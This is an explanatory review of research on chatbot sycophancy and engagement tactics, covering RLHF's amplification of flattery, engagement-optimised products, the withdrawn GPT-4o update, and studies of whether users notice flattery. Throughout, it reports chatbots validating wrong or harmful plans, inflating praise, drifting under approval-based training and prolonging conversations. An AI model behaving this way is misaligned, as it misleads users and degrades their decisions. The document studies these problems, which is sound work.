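# Whether users can recognise and resist flattery and engagement tactics in chatbots

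## The behaviour, the motives behind it and the steps to resisting it

People use chatbots to look things up, draft and check their work, get advice and, with some products, have company. Users and researchers have complained for several years that chatbots agree too readily, praise weak work and prolong conversations. The companies that run chatbots can earn money from this behaviour, so it matters whether users notice it and whether noticing it helps them.

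In an invented case, Ruth tells a chatbot that she plans to leave her job and put her savings into a shop that sells only candles. She has no lease, supplier or sales estimate. The chatbot tells her that the idea is bold and that she clearly has an instinct for what customers want. When she thanks it and says she is going to bed, it replies that it has three names for the shop and asks whether she would like to hear them.

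The praise is an instance of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or praise users when this isn't warranted. The offer of names is engagement-driven behaviour, which prolongs or increases use without serving the user's purpose, whether someone designed it or training produced it by accident. Companion apps, which are chatbots sold as a friend, partner or confidant, sometimes respond similarly when a user says goodbye.

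Whether a reply meets either definition depends on its context as well as its wording. If Ruth had sold candles from a market stall for two years at a profit, the same praise might be fair, and if she had asked for help with a name, the offer would serve her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) takes context into account by counting agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction, qualification or resistance.

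Sycophancy also includes more than open flattery. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the image of themselves that people want others to see. A chatbot can protect Ruth's face by validating her feelings, by hedging when she needs a clear answer, or by accepting her framing, for example by discussing names for her shop but not whether she should open one. It can also take her side in a quarrel, whichever side she is on. The 11 models tested, from 2024 and 2025, validated the user in 72% of replies to requests for advice, compared with 22% for human respondents. When given each party's account of the same moral conflict, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. Users can't normally make this comparison, because they see the reply to only one account.

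### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, then commonly adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to build a reward model, a second program that predicts how much people would like a given reply, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If the people comparing replies tend to pick those that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to give such replies higher scores.

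Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training on raters' preferences changes the probability of each reply. In the standard model of how a rater chooses between two replies, the choice depends on the difference between their rewards. If the difference is 0.2, the rater picks the reply with the higher reward about 55 times in 100. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(β × r), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

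Suppose, for illustration, that before this stage a model endorses plans like Ruth's in 40% of replies and questions them in 60%, and that every endorsing reply gets a reward 0.2 higher than every questioning one. With β at 5, endorsements rise to 64% of replies. With β at 10 they rise to 83%, although the raters still prefer them only 55 times in 100. The size of the shift also depends on the product of the two starting shares, so training has few endorsements to amplify in a model that already questions such plans nearly every time. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused drift in every configuration they considered.

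In real preference data, people favour validating or agreeable replies only slightly. In advice queries from three datasets, Cheng and colleagues found validation in 38% of the replies that people preferred and 33% of those they rejected, and they say this reward for sycophancy may be inadvertent. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, graded three datasets of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points of all comparisons. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

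The averages hide a large difference between two groups of raters. Where users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors who voted on an open comparison site, but slightly negative among annotators another project had recruited in five countries to capture diverse values. This weakens the simple explanation that chatbots flatter because people like it. A narrower explanation remains possible. How much a chatbot flatters may depend on whose approval developers collect and on what sort of question, and by Shapira's arithmetic a modest preference among raters can become a marked habit in the chatbot.

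Flattery can come from automated judges as well as human raters. These judges are language models that developers use to grade replies against written criteria such as supportiveness or empathy. In one small model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that emphasising such criteria raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with suppressing them. They had picked criteria likely to have this effect, so the result establishes a plausible mechanism but gives little evidence of how often it operates. Personalisation had a larger effect. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. A memory feature added for convenience may therefore also increase flattery.

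Developers can also train chatbots on the reactions of ordinary users instead of hired raters. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, rewarded Meta's assistant for replies likely to attract a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. In a live test, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts than the baseline and became noticeably more cheerful, but its helpfulness scores fell. It also began to say goodbye needlessly, because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation and the training had therefore rewarded farewells. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. The models trained on hearts also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

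Meta did not intend its chatbot to keep saying goodbye. The case also shows that approval and time spent can diverge, since training for heart reactions made the chatbot's replies sweeter but led it to invite users to continue less often.

### What companies measure and what they sell

Other teams deliberately aim to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which were "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Before adopting a new version, the team ran a seven-day A/B test in which randomly chosen users got the new model while others kept the current one. The team compared how regularly users engaged (breadth) and how much those who engaged used the product (depth). Seven of the eight models released after launch improved on the baseline, with gains of up to 8.8%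 in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The team also trained a model to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used its predictions to help select training examples.

Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Cheerful replies are not necessarily sycophantic, and people use social chatbots for entertainment and company, so longer use may be what they want. The engagement figures can't be used to distinguish users who enjoyed a conversation from those who meant to stop sooner. The same limitation applies to *PaRT* (2025), a system that lets a social chatbot raise its own topics based on a profile of the user. Its main measure of success in a seven-day test was average conversation length, which rose from 297 to 362 seconds.

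Meta's team pushed the twelfth version of its chatbot too hard towards high predicted scores. Its replies filled up with emojis, engagement depth was 2.9% lower, and the team changed course. If that is typical, engagement tests filter out clumsy ingratiation, which puts users off, but not the forms that users like or do not notice.

Product tests can favour flattery even when no one has asked for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the rate at which users came back had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. That month, they write, the company released a sycophantic update to its GPT-4o model that had done well on this measure, then withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly blames a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

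OpenAI says publicly that it does not set out to hold attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time spent. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. But people may return for other reasons, and their visits are commercially valuable either way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an internal OpenAI memo from October 2025 that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of that year.

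A company's incentives depend on how it charges. A monthly subscription brings in a fixed sum, so further messages within the month earn nothing and use computing power. The company therefore gains more if Ruth is in a good mood and returns tomorrow than if she stays another half-hour tonight. With advertising, longer conversations leave room for more advertisements, and the best moment to show one is when the user is about to choose something. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* presents advertising and commerce inside ChatGPT in these terms, on condition that the company labels the options clearly.

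In-app purchases work differently, since they charge for particular messages or features and so let companies profit from users' attachment. A former OpenAI employee told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that when the companion app Replika began to charge for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and anxiety.

If Ruth now concludes that the company built the chatbot to flatter her, she may be only partly right. Someone may have designed the offer of three names to keep her there, or it may be a habit of phrasing that raters liked. The praise may come from training the chatbot to win approval, which nobody intended as flattery, and the company may have kept that version because testers came back to it. A profit motive can operate through that choice alone, even if no engineer wrote an instruction to flatter. If Ruth later reads a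 sincere denial from the company, she may drop her guard, although the chatbot's praise is as inflated as before. How much she should discount the praise depends on how far it exceeds what the plan deserves, whatever the cause.

### The persuasion knowledge model

Researchers study this kind of suspicion using a theory from consumer research. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that earlier theories had ignored "persuasion knowledge", which is what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, an agent attempts to persuade a target, who interprets the attempt and responds to it. People constantly switch between these roles and use the same knowledge in both.

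The textbook section *Persuasion and attitude change* divides persuasion knowledge into beliefs about which tactics marketers use, how those tactics act on the mind, how effective and appropriate they are, what the marketer wants, and what the target's own goals are in responding. Someone can hold some of these beliefs and lack others. For example, a shopper may know that free samples increase sales and still think them fair. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, similarly describe the concept as covering knowledge of common tactics and assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

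The best-known idea in the model is the "change of meaning". Once a person recognises an action as a persuasion tactic, they interpret it differently and respond to it differently. *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* gives the example of Instagram influencers, whose followers took their posts for a friend's recommendations until they learned about sponsorship and reinterpreted the posts as persuasion. Ruth at first reads the sentence about her instinct for customers as information about herself. After the change of meaning, she reads it as information about the chatbot and learns little about candles from it. Under the model, she does not have to reject it. She may be irritated or amused, or decide that she enjoys the encouragement and will carry on.

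Friestad and Wright's account fits chatbots imperfectly because it concerns marketers, who want something and choose a tactic to get it. A chatbot earns no commission for praising a user. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) address this by defining manipulation by how it works. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The definition doesn't require intent, so unintended flattery can meet it. They also point out that a long conversation allows persuasion to proceed in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps. A sales pitch usually has a recognisable beginning, but a conversation spread over weeks may have no moment at which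 its meaning changes and the user starts to see it as persuasion.

### Four steps and their losses

The parts of the model suggest a sequence of four steps a user has to take to protect herself through suspicion: notice the behaviour, infer a motive behind it, judge it unwelcome, and correct for it. She draws on her beliefs about tactics to notice the behaviour, on her beliefs about the agent's goals to infer the motive, on her beliefs about appropriateness to make the judgement, and on her knowledge of coping to make the correction. This sequence is a simplification for comparing studies, and Friestad and Wright did not propose it as a fixed order.

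Recognition, in what follows, means only the noticing: seeing that a particular message is flattery, promotion or an attempt to prolong use. Resistance means a measurable reduction in the tactic's effect on belief, choice or time spent, and it comes at the far end of the chain. With invented probabilities, the distance between them looks like this:

| Step | Share who pass, of those who reach it | Users left out of 100 |
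|---|---|---|
| Notice the behaviour | 80% | 80 |
| Infer a motive | 75% | 60 |
| Judge it unwelcome | 75% | 45 |
| Correct for it | 60% | 27 |

Although a clear majority of users pass each step, 73 in 100 end up unprotected. Making the behaviour obvious enough for everyone to notice would raise the number protected from 27 to only 34. Even with a 90% pass rate at each of the four steps, about a third of users would be unprotected.

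Real users will not fit the table exactly. Some are protected by other habits. Ruth, for example, needs no theory about chatbots if she always shows her plans to an accountant. Others may notice that the chatbot praises everything and discount its praise without wondering why it does so. Correction also comes in degrees, and the right amount is hard to judge without some idea of what an honest reply would have been. Users can discount too little and stay partly misled, or discount everything and dismiss deserved praise. What counts as correction also depends on the tactic. For inflated praise it means a lower estimate of the plan, for the three shop names it means going to bed, and for a product recommendation it may mean looking at a competitor's price.

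### Why a lower rating does not prove resistance

Studies of persuasion often ask people what they think of the persuader. People tend to like and trust a persuader less when they suspect ulterior motives, meaning an unstated interest in a sale, a subscription or longer use. A lower rating does not show that they resisted the persuasion, because it measures their opinion of the chatbot rather than of the choice they are making. A user deciding about a candle shop, for example, can find the chatbot insincere and still become more confident in the shop. People may also be fond of a flatterer whose compliments they no longer give weight to.

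A hypothetical experiment shows what a test of resistance needs. Participants discuss a weak business plan with either a neutral or a flattering chatbot, then estimate the plan's chance of success. Without a warning, the neutral group's average estimate is 40% and the flattering group's is 52%, so flattery raises the estimate by 12 percentage points. The researchers then repeat the experiment with a warning that chatbots may flatter, and trust in both chatbots drops.

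If the estimates remain at 40% without flattery and 52% with it, the warning has only damaged the chatbots' reputation. If they become 40% and 46%, the warning has halved the effect of the flattery, which is resistance. If they become 34% and 46%, the warning has made both groups less optimistic about the plan, and flattery still raises estimates by 12 points. A study that tested only the flattering chatbot would record the same fall from 52% to 46% in the last two cases, so it could not distinguish resistance from a general drop in optimism.

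## Whether users notice flattery and unwarranted agreement

To notice flattery, users have to recognise both that the chatbot is praising or agreeing with them and that an honest reply would have been less favourable. People can often recognise the praise or agreement when asked about it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which compares a chatbot that affirms users' views with a neutral one, used participants' perceptions as one check that each behaved as intended. Judging whether an honest reply would have been less favourable is harder, since people tend to consult a chatbot when they don't already know the answer. For example, a user who asks about her candle shop can see that the reply is favourable, but she can't tell from it whether a candid adviser would also like the shop.

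In many experiments, researchers ask users how good, trustworthy or biased a chatbot was, rather than asking directly whether it flattered them. These ratings are only indirect evidence of whether users noticed flattery. A user who recognised that a reply was flattery would be unlikely to call it objective, but might still enjoy it.

### Advice about the user's own conduct

The largest experiments on personal advice concern quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers on 11,587 requests and statements. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that these posters did, but the models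 sided with them 51% of the time. When users described harmful or dishonest plans, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, the models endorsed them 47% of the time on average.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in one of four disputes from the forum, without knowing the forum's verdict. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot set up either to endorse users or to disagree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in an earlier version of the paper that they steered people towards ambiguous and fairly minor conflicts so that participants' opinions could change.

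Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table gives the average rating after an endorsing reply minus the average after a critical one.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
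| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own dispute, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The differences were smaller but still clear when people discussed their own conflicts. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after endorsing ones.

Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. They often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective.

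These ratings are imperfect evidence of whether users notice flattery, because each participant saw only one chatbot, either endorsing or critical. Some may have rated the critical chatbot lower because it annoyed them, which would produce the same gap even if the endorsing one had fooled nobody. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. That tendency also makes flattery harder to notice, because users who read approval into a neutral reply have no clear idea of what a reply without flattery looks like.

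The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, an omission that is easy to miss for someone who sees the quarrel the same way. Warm, human-sounding wording did not significantly change how strongly participants felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends, and neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI.

### Political opinions and perceived bias

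In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues asked people how biased they thought a chatbot was. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans chatted briefly with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their view, another with a version instructed to question it, and a third with a version given no special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

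Validating conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones reduced both. Yet participants tended to see the validating chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as highly biased. Both were biased, because one supported whatever opinion the user held and the other opposed it. Rathje and colleagues describe participants' failure to notice the bias that favoured them as "blindness to sycophantic AI". If people judge bias by how far a reply departs from their own opinion, they will always see a sycophantic reply as fair.

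The third experiment tested two parts of sycophancy separately. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed. The effect on attitudes came mainly from one-sided facts, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A user who spots and discounts the compliments may still accept a list of accurate facts without realising that the chatbot has left out the ones on the other side.

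More recent ratings are consistent with this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) prepared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, one instructed to put accuracy first, and two with milder or stronger instructions to agree. In a test where a simulated user kept insisting on wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60% and the most sycophantic one 9%. The researchers then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, each with one version. Participants gave the accuracy-first version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. They rated the ordinary and the openly sycophantic versions about the same.

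Naveed and Fain found no measurable loss of trust in a chatbot that abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure, but their participants had not seen it do so. The participants discussed content moderation, the four-day week and plastic bans, which have no agreed answer. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone along with its readiness to agree, so people may have disliked bluntness more than accuracy. Unlike Rathje and colleagues, Naveed and Fain found no significant difference between versions in how often people changed their opinions, so people who fail to notice sycophancy aren't always swayed by it.

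### Recognition when someone asks about manipulation

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29 and showed each of them 11 short scenarios. Each scenario paired a reply containing a manipulative feature with a neutral reply to the same request. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive. The researchers counted participants as recognising the manipulation if they picked out the manipulative reply and could explain what was wrong with it.

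The researchers count 310 of the 374 comparisons (82.9%) as recognised. The rate varied by tactic. It was 91% for brand favouritism, where the assistant answered a question about bedroom lighting with product suggestions. It was 56% for padding, where the assistant explained a simple coding bug at needless length, and 50% for excessive flattery, where it made an inflated guess at the user's IQ.

The overall figure looks too high. Shi and colleagues also report that participants recognised about 7.5 of the 11 tactics on average, which is 68%, and the counts for individual tactics can't add up to 310. The overall figure may include participants who saw nothing wrong at first but changed their minds after the interviewer explained the tactic. This would also explain why 17 participants are counted as recognising flattery in one part of the paper and 25 in another. The rates for individual tactics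 are a better guide, and by those rates flattery and padding were among the least recognised.

Even these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, mainly because participants were also shown a neutral reply, which ordinary users don't see. In one scenario, a user says they have stopped taking their medication and the chatbot congratulates them. One participant found the praise heart-warming until they read the more responsible reply beside it and wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?"

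The researchers avoided mentioning manipulation when they recruited people, but hearing the same question 11 times would also prompt anyone to look for something suspicious. Participants were reading somebody else's conversation, and it is easier to doubt a compliment on a stranger's intelligence than on one's own. They also had no task to finish, so they could pay attention to how the replies were worded.

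Testing people on single scenarios may have raised the detection rate most for brand favouritism, since people notice sponsored steering far less often in live conversations. Long use could make flattery easier to notice, because someone who has been told that 50 questions in a row were excellent has more evidence than a single scenario can provide.

Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 comparisons where they were counted as having recognised the manipulation. For flattery, they did so in 8 of 25 such comparisons. One participant who preferred the flattering reply did not entirely believe the IQ estimate but liked getting a definite, generous number.

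### Whether checkable answers help

Unwarranted agreement should be easier to catch on factual questions, because the chatbot can turn out to be wrong. An early experiment supports this, with some reservations. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) asked 100 people three questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Participants wrote down an answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final answer. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version customised to agree with whatever they had said. After the first question, they could stop consulting the chatbot. In the standard group, 47 of 50 people used the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the sycophantic group.

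Carro told half of each group the correct answer after every question. Among users of the sycophantic version, self-reported trust fell significantly only in the half who learned the answers. In the other half, 16 people followed the chatbot throughout, but 15 of them said its replies were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 said this was because it kept agreeing with them. Following it only meant keeping their own answer, which the chatbot had repeated back to them. The figure of 29 therefore probably overstates how many people trusted the sycophantic chatbot.

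The agreement in this experiment was blatant, as Carro points out, and participants knew they were using a customised version. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to ordinary work. They asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two prediction models, each with four planted errors. The students worked on one model with a chatbot that supported their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them. The two chatbots behaved similarly when a question contained no mistake.

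The students could measure their model's performance as they worked. They achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement.

When the researchers asked about differences between the two chatbots, seven students described something related to agreement, such as one chatbot merely confirming their ideas. Five had noticed only other differences, such as tone or formatting, and 12 had noticed none. Ratings of helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, although a sample of 24 could be too small to detect a modest difference. The students sensed that the corrective chatbot had offered more alternatives and that their work with it had gone better, but several blamed themselves for the difference. One thought they had asked the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions,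 and another thought it had given no alternatives because they had not asked openly enough.

The students could thus tell from a poor result that something had gone wrong, but not what. Carro's participants had one fact, one answer and a chatbot that echoed them, so the cause was easy to find. A prediction model may perform poorly because of the data, the code, the advice or the question, and a novice has good reason to suspect the question. The students had also used both chatbots on different problems, so they never saw two replies to the same mistake, whereas in Shi's interviews they would have.

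Neither frequent chatbot use nor familiarity with the subject predicted who noticed the sycophancy. But sycophancy did less damage to the beliefs of frequent users, so people may pick up habits that protect them from it even when they don't notice it.

A chatbot can sometimes support a user's wrong belief without saying anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers with the help of examples. Those who got random examples that fitted the rule discovered it 29.5% of the time, nearly five times as often as those who used an unmodified chatbot. The chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the participant's guess. Such examples can all be correct even when the guess is wrong, so checking each one would not reveal the mistake.

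### Tests that users devise

Some users run their own experiments. For *AI Sycophancy*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit in the second half of 2025. They searched for words associated with sycophancy, so their sample over-represents people who had already noticed it and can't be used to estimate what share of all users do.

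These users describe informal versions of the checks a researcher would run. Each check gives them information that a single reply lacks, but it can also mislead them.

| Check | What the user can learn | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an idea with a deliberate flaw | Whether the chatbot objects to bad ideas | It may catch obvious flaws and excuse subtle ones |
| Write as the other person in a quarrel | Whether the verdict depends on who is asking | The second account may contain different facts |
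| Ask another chatbot or an older version | Whether a less favourable reply is available | Both may flatter |
| Ask again without hinting at the preferred answer | Whether the hint shaped the reply | The wording may still give the preference away |

One user, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately fed it weak business logic and found that it supported every suggestion. Another described a furious character berating someone, and ChatGPT agreed that the character had lashed out. When the user then claimed to be that character and insisted they had been calm, ChatGPT said it wished others were as collected. The models in the *ELEPHANT* tests often cleared both parties to a conflict, so a user who describes a conflict from both sides has a fair chance of exposing this tendency to agree.

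All these checks take effort, and people are unlikely to bother unless they already suspect something. The checks also reveal more about the chatbot than about the question. If Ruth invents a hopeless shop and the chatbot praises it, she learns that its praise for her real shop is weak evidence, but not that her shop is a bad idea. One Reddit user seems to have overcorrected. ChatGPT had convinced them that their project would succeed, and when they learned of its people-pleasing, they lost all motivation and wrote that they could no longer tell what was real.

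Others noticed the flattery and liked it. Noshin and colleagues estimate, from a rough count of emotional words, that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10% were positive about it or related behaviour, often because people wanted support in a difficult period. Users also disagreed about whether to blame training on human ratings, a business decision to keep people engaged, or users themselves.

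### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In one case, the public noticed sycophancy within days. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update, which it described as "overly flattering or agreeable".

Most of the evidence OpenAI had before the release was misleading. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company concedes that it focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it added that the small number of users who tried the update in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off but did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the favourable results.

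Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users complained of excessive flattery soon after the release. Some users tested ChatGPT with deliberately flawed prompts. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

Ordinary users found in days what professionals had missed because they could compare ChatGPT's replies with those of the week before, and the change was large and sudden. They could also show one another the most absurd replies, while each person in a live test sees only their own conversations. A thumbs-up in such a test shows that the person liked a reply, but the reply could still be flattery.

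The speed of the complaints does not show that most users noticed. If one in 1,000 of 100 million users spots a problem, that is 100,000 people, more than enough for a public outcry. The other 99.9 million may have believed the praise for their questions. A steady level of flattery is also harder to spot than a sudden increase. The unmodified model that Naveed and Fain tested in 2026 validated users in 78% of replies, and participants did not mark it down.

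### What gives flattery away and what hides it

Exaggeration is the cue users mention most readily. The Reddit users list openings such as "Perfect" and "Absolutely phenomenal question". One of Shi's participants objected that a flattering reply offered no real explanation, and some students in Bo and colleagues' study said that outside the experiment they treat an upbeat, agreeable tone as a sign that the answer may be wrong. This habit is sensible, but it catches only the crudest cases, because a chatbot can agree without good reason and still avoid superlatives. The students did not detect sycophancy in a chatbot that simply supported their mistakes, and warm wording made little difference to Cheng's participants.

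Users learn more from an error they can check, if they can trace it to the chatbot. Comparison seems to help most, because they can see what a less flattering reply would have looked like. It works best with two replies to the same question, or with the same chatbot before and after a change. When users compare two chatbots on different tasks, there are too many other possible explanations for the difference in replies.

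Flattery is harder to recognise because people expect politeness. Shi and colleagues found that participants often took compliments as ordinary courtesy and long-windedness as thoroughness. Participants intent on getting an answer overlooked the rest of the response. Others doubted themselves more than the chatbot. One participant, who rated their knowledge of AI at 1 out of 5, said they would assume the chatbot was right to place them in the top 1 or 2% for intelligence.

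Flattery and unwarranted agreement are even harder to recognise on personal topics, because there is seldom an answer to look up and the only account of events is the user's own. The greatest obstacle may be agreement with what the user already believes, since people look for mistakes when a reply surprises them. If a user thinks she has an instinct for what customers want, a chatbot that tells her so will seem perceptive.

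## When people suspect a commercial motive

A user who notices that a chatbot flatters her may put it down to good manners, a quirk of the software, or a company that wants her to keep paying. Only the last explanation involves an ulterior motive, and people often don't think of it. Much of the research on when people suspect such a motive is about shop assistants, who have an obvious reason to tell a customer that a jacket suits her.

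### Motive and attention

Customers who know a lot about sales tactics do not always use that knowledge. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) proposes that customers use it when they infer that a remark may have a selling motive. Whether they infer this depends on how easily such a motive comes to mind (its "accessibility") and on how much attention they have to spare.

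The researchers varied accessibility through timing, according to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*. The salesperson complimented the customer either before the purchase, when the compliment could help close the sale, or afterwards, when it apparently could not. The researchers varied attention by comparing customers, who have to choose, listen and answer at the same time, with observers, who only have to watch.

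When the selling motive was obvious, both busy customers and observers considered it in judging the salesperson. When it was less obvious, the busy customers thought the salesperson more sincere than the observers did. This is because people judge a remark in two stages. They automatically form a first impression, such as that the salesperson seems nice. Correcting that impression by asking what the salesperson stands to gain takes effort, and a busy customer may never do it.

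Two further results support this account. Prompting people to think about unrelated ideas could stop even observers from becoming suspicious. Reminding busy customers of persuaders' motives, in a context unrelated to the shop, made them more suspicious, but general reminders of sales tactics had little effect. If the same is true of chatbots, a user who has read that they flatter people may still believe a compliment is sincere, because she has learned about the tactic without thinking about who gains from it.

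### The wish to believe a compliment

Customers, unlike observers, are also the ones being praised. As Rogers, Sezer and Klein recount in *Too Naïve to Lead* (2023), the psychologist Roos Vonk argued in 2002 that people judge their flatterers kindly because they want to believe good things about themselves. Observers don't have this reason to be kind, and they more often suspect a selfish motive.

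Vonk's encyclopedia entry, *Ingratiation*, adds that observers recognise flattery most easily when the flatterer depends on the person being flattered, as an employee depends on a boss. If the flatterer is sincere, or at least unaware of flattering, neither side has much reason to examine the flattery.

According to ISHN's *Flattery may get you somewhere with employees*, college students in Vonk's experiments generally liked people who praised them, whether or not they thought the praise was true. Disbelieving a compliment is therefore different from suspecting the person who gives it.

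Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth that she has an instinct for what customers want. If she accepts the praise because she is busy, as in Campbell and Kirmani's explanation, she should become more doubtful when she rereads it the next morning with nothing else to do. If she accepts it because she would like it to be true, as in Vonk's, rereading it may not make her more doubtful, and she might think of more evidence for her instinct. Both explanations could be right. The effect of reminders suggests that attention and accessibility matter, but it doesn't rule out a wish to believe.

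Observers are biased too. HKUST (2016) describes research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta in which shoppers who overheard a salesperson praise another customer had conflicting emotions. Their gut reaction was negative even when the praise seemed sincere. Rogers and colleagues found that people who see a leader do favours for a flatterer often conclude that the leader was naive. But the leader may have seen through the flattery and granted the favour anyway. A friend who reads Ruth's chatbot conversation over her shoulder is likely to be more suspicious than Ruth, but could be wrong about both the chatbot and how much Ruth believes it.

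Observers are not always suspicious, either. Cavazza and Guidetti, in *Captatio Benevolentiae*, had 63 Italian students read a speech by a fictitious candidate in a student election. In some versions, the candidate said he had always valued the students of their department. Students who read this compliment rated him higher than those who didn't, and did not rate him as more manipulative or hypocritical. In a second experiment, a candidate for political office addressed either students or farmers, and flattery again improved his ratings, both from the group he praised and from the group he didn't. Although everyone knows that candidates want votes, a single mild compliment did not make people think about that motive.

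### Suspicion that goes too far

In some shops, customers are more suspicious than Campbell and Kirmani's theory predicts. *Christmas Clerks Beware* (Chan, 2006) describes a study by Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke of 102 students who bought sunglasses at a kiosk on a Canadian campus. The clerk told some students before they paid that the sunglasses looked good on them, told others the same thing after they paid, and had an ordinary chat with a comparison group. Students distrusted the flattering clerk even when they had already paid. According to Florida State University (2007), the researchers wanted to know whether such distrust comes from deliberate or automatic thinking. Dahl told Chan that a negative reaction was consumers' "default position".

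The work grew out of Main's doctoral thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions* (2004). People who imagined hearing a compliment before a purchase allowed for the selling motive about as much as they should have. Those who imagined hearing it afterwards were more negative than the situation warranted. Real shoppers paid even less attention to timing and reacted mainly to whether the clerk had flattered them at all. Main calls this excessive suspicion of other people's intentions the sinister attribution error.

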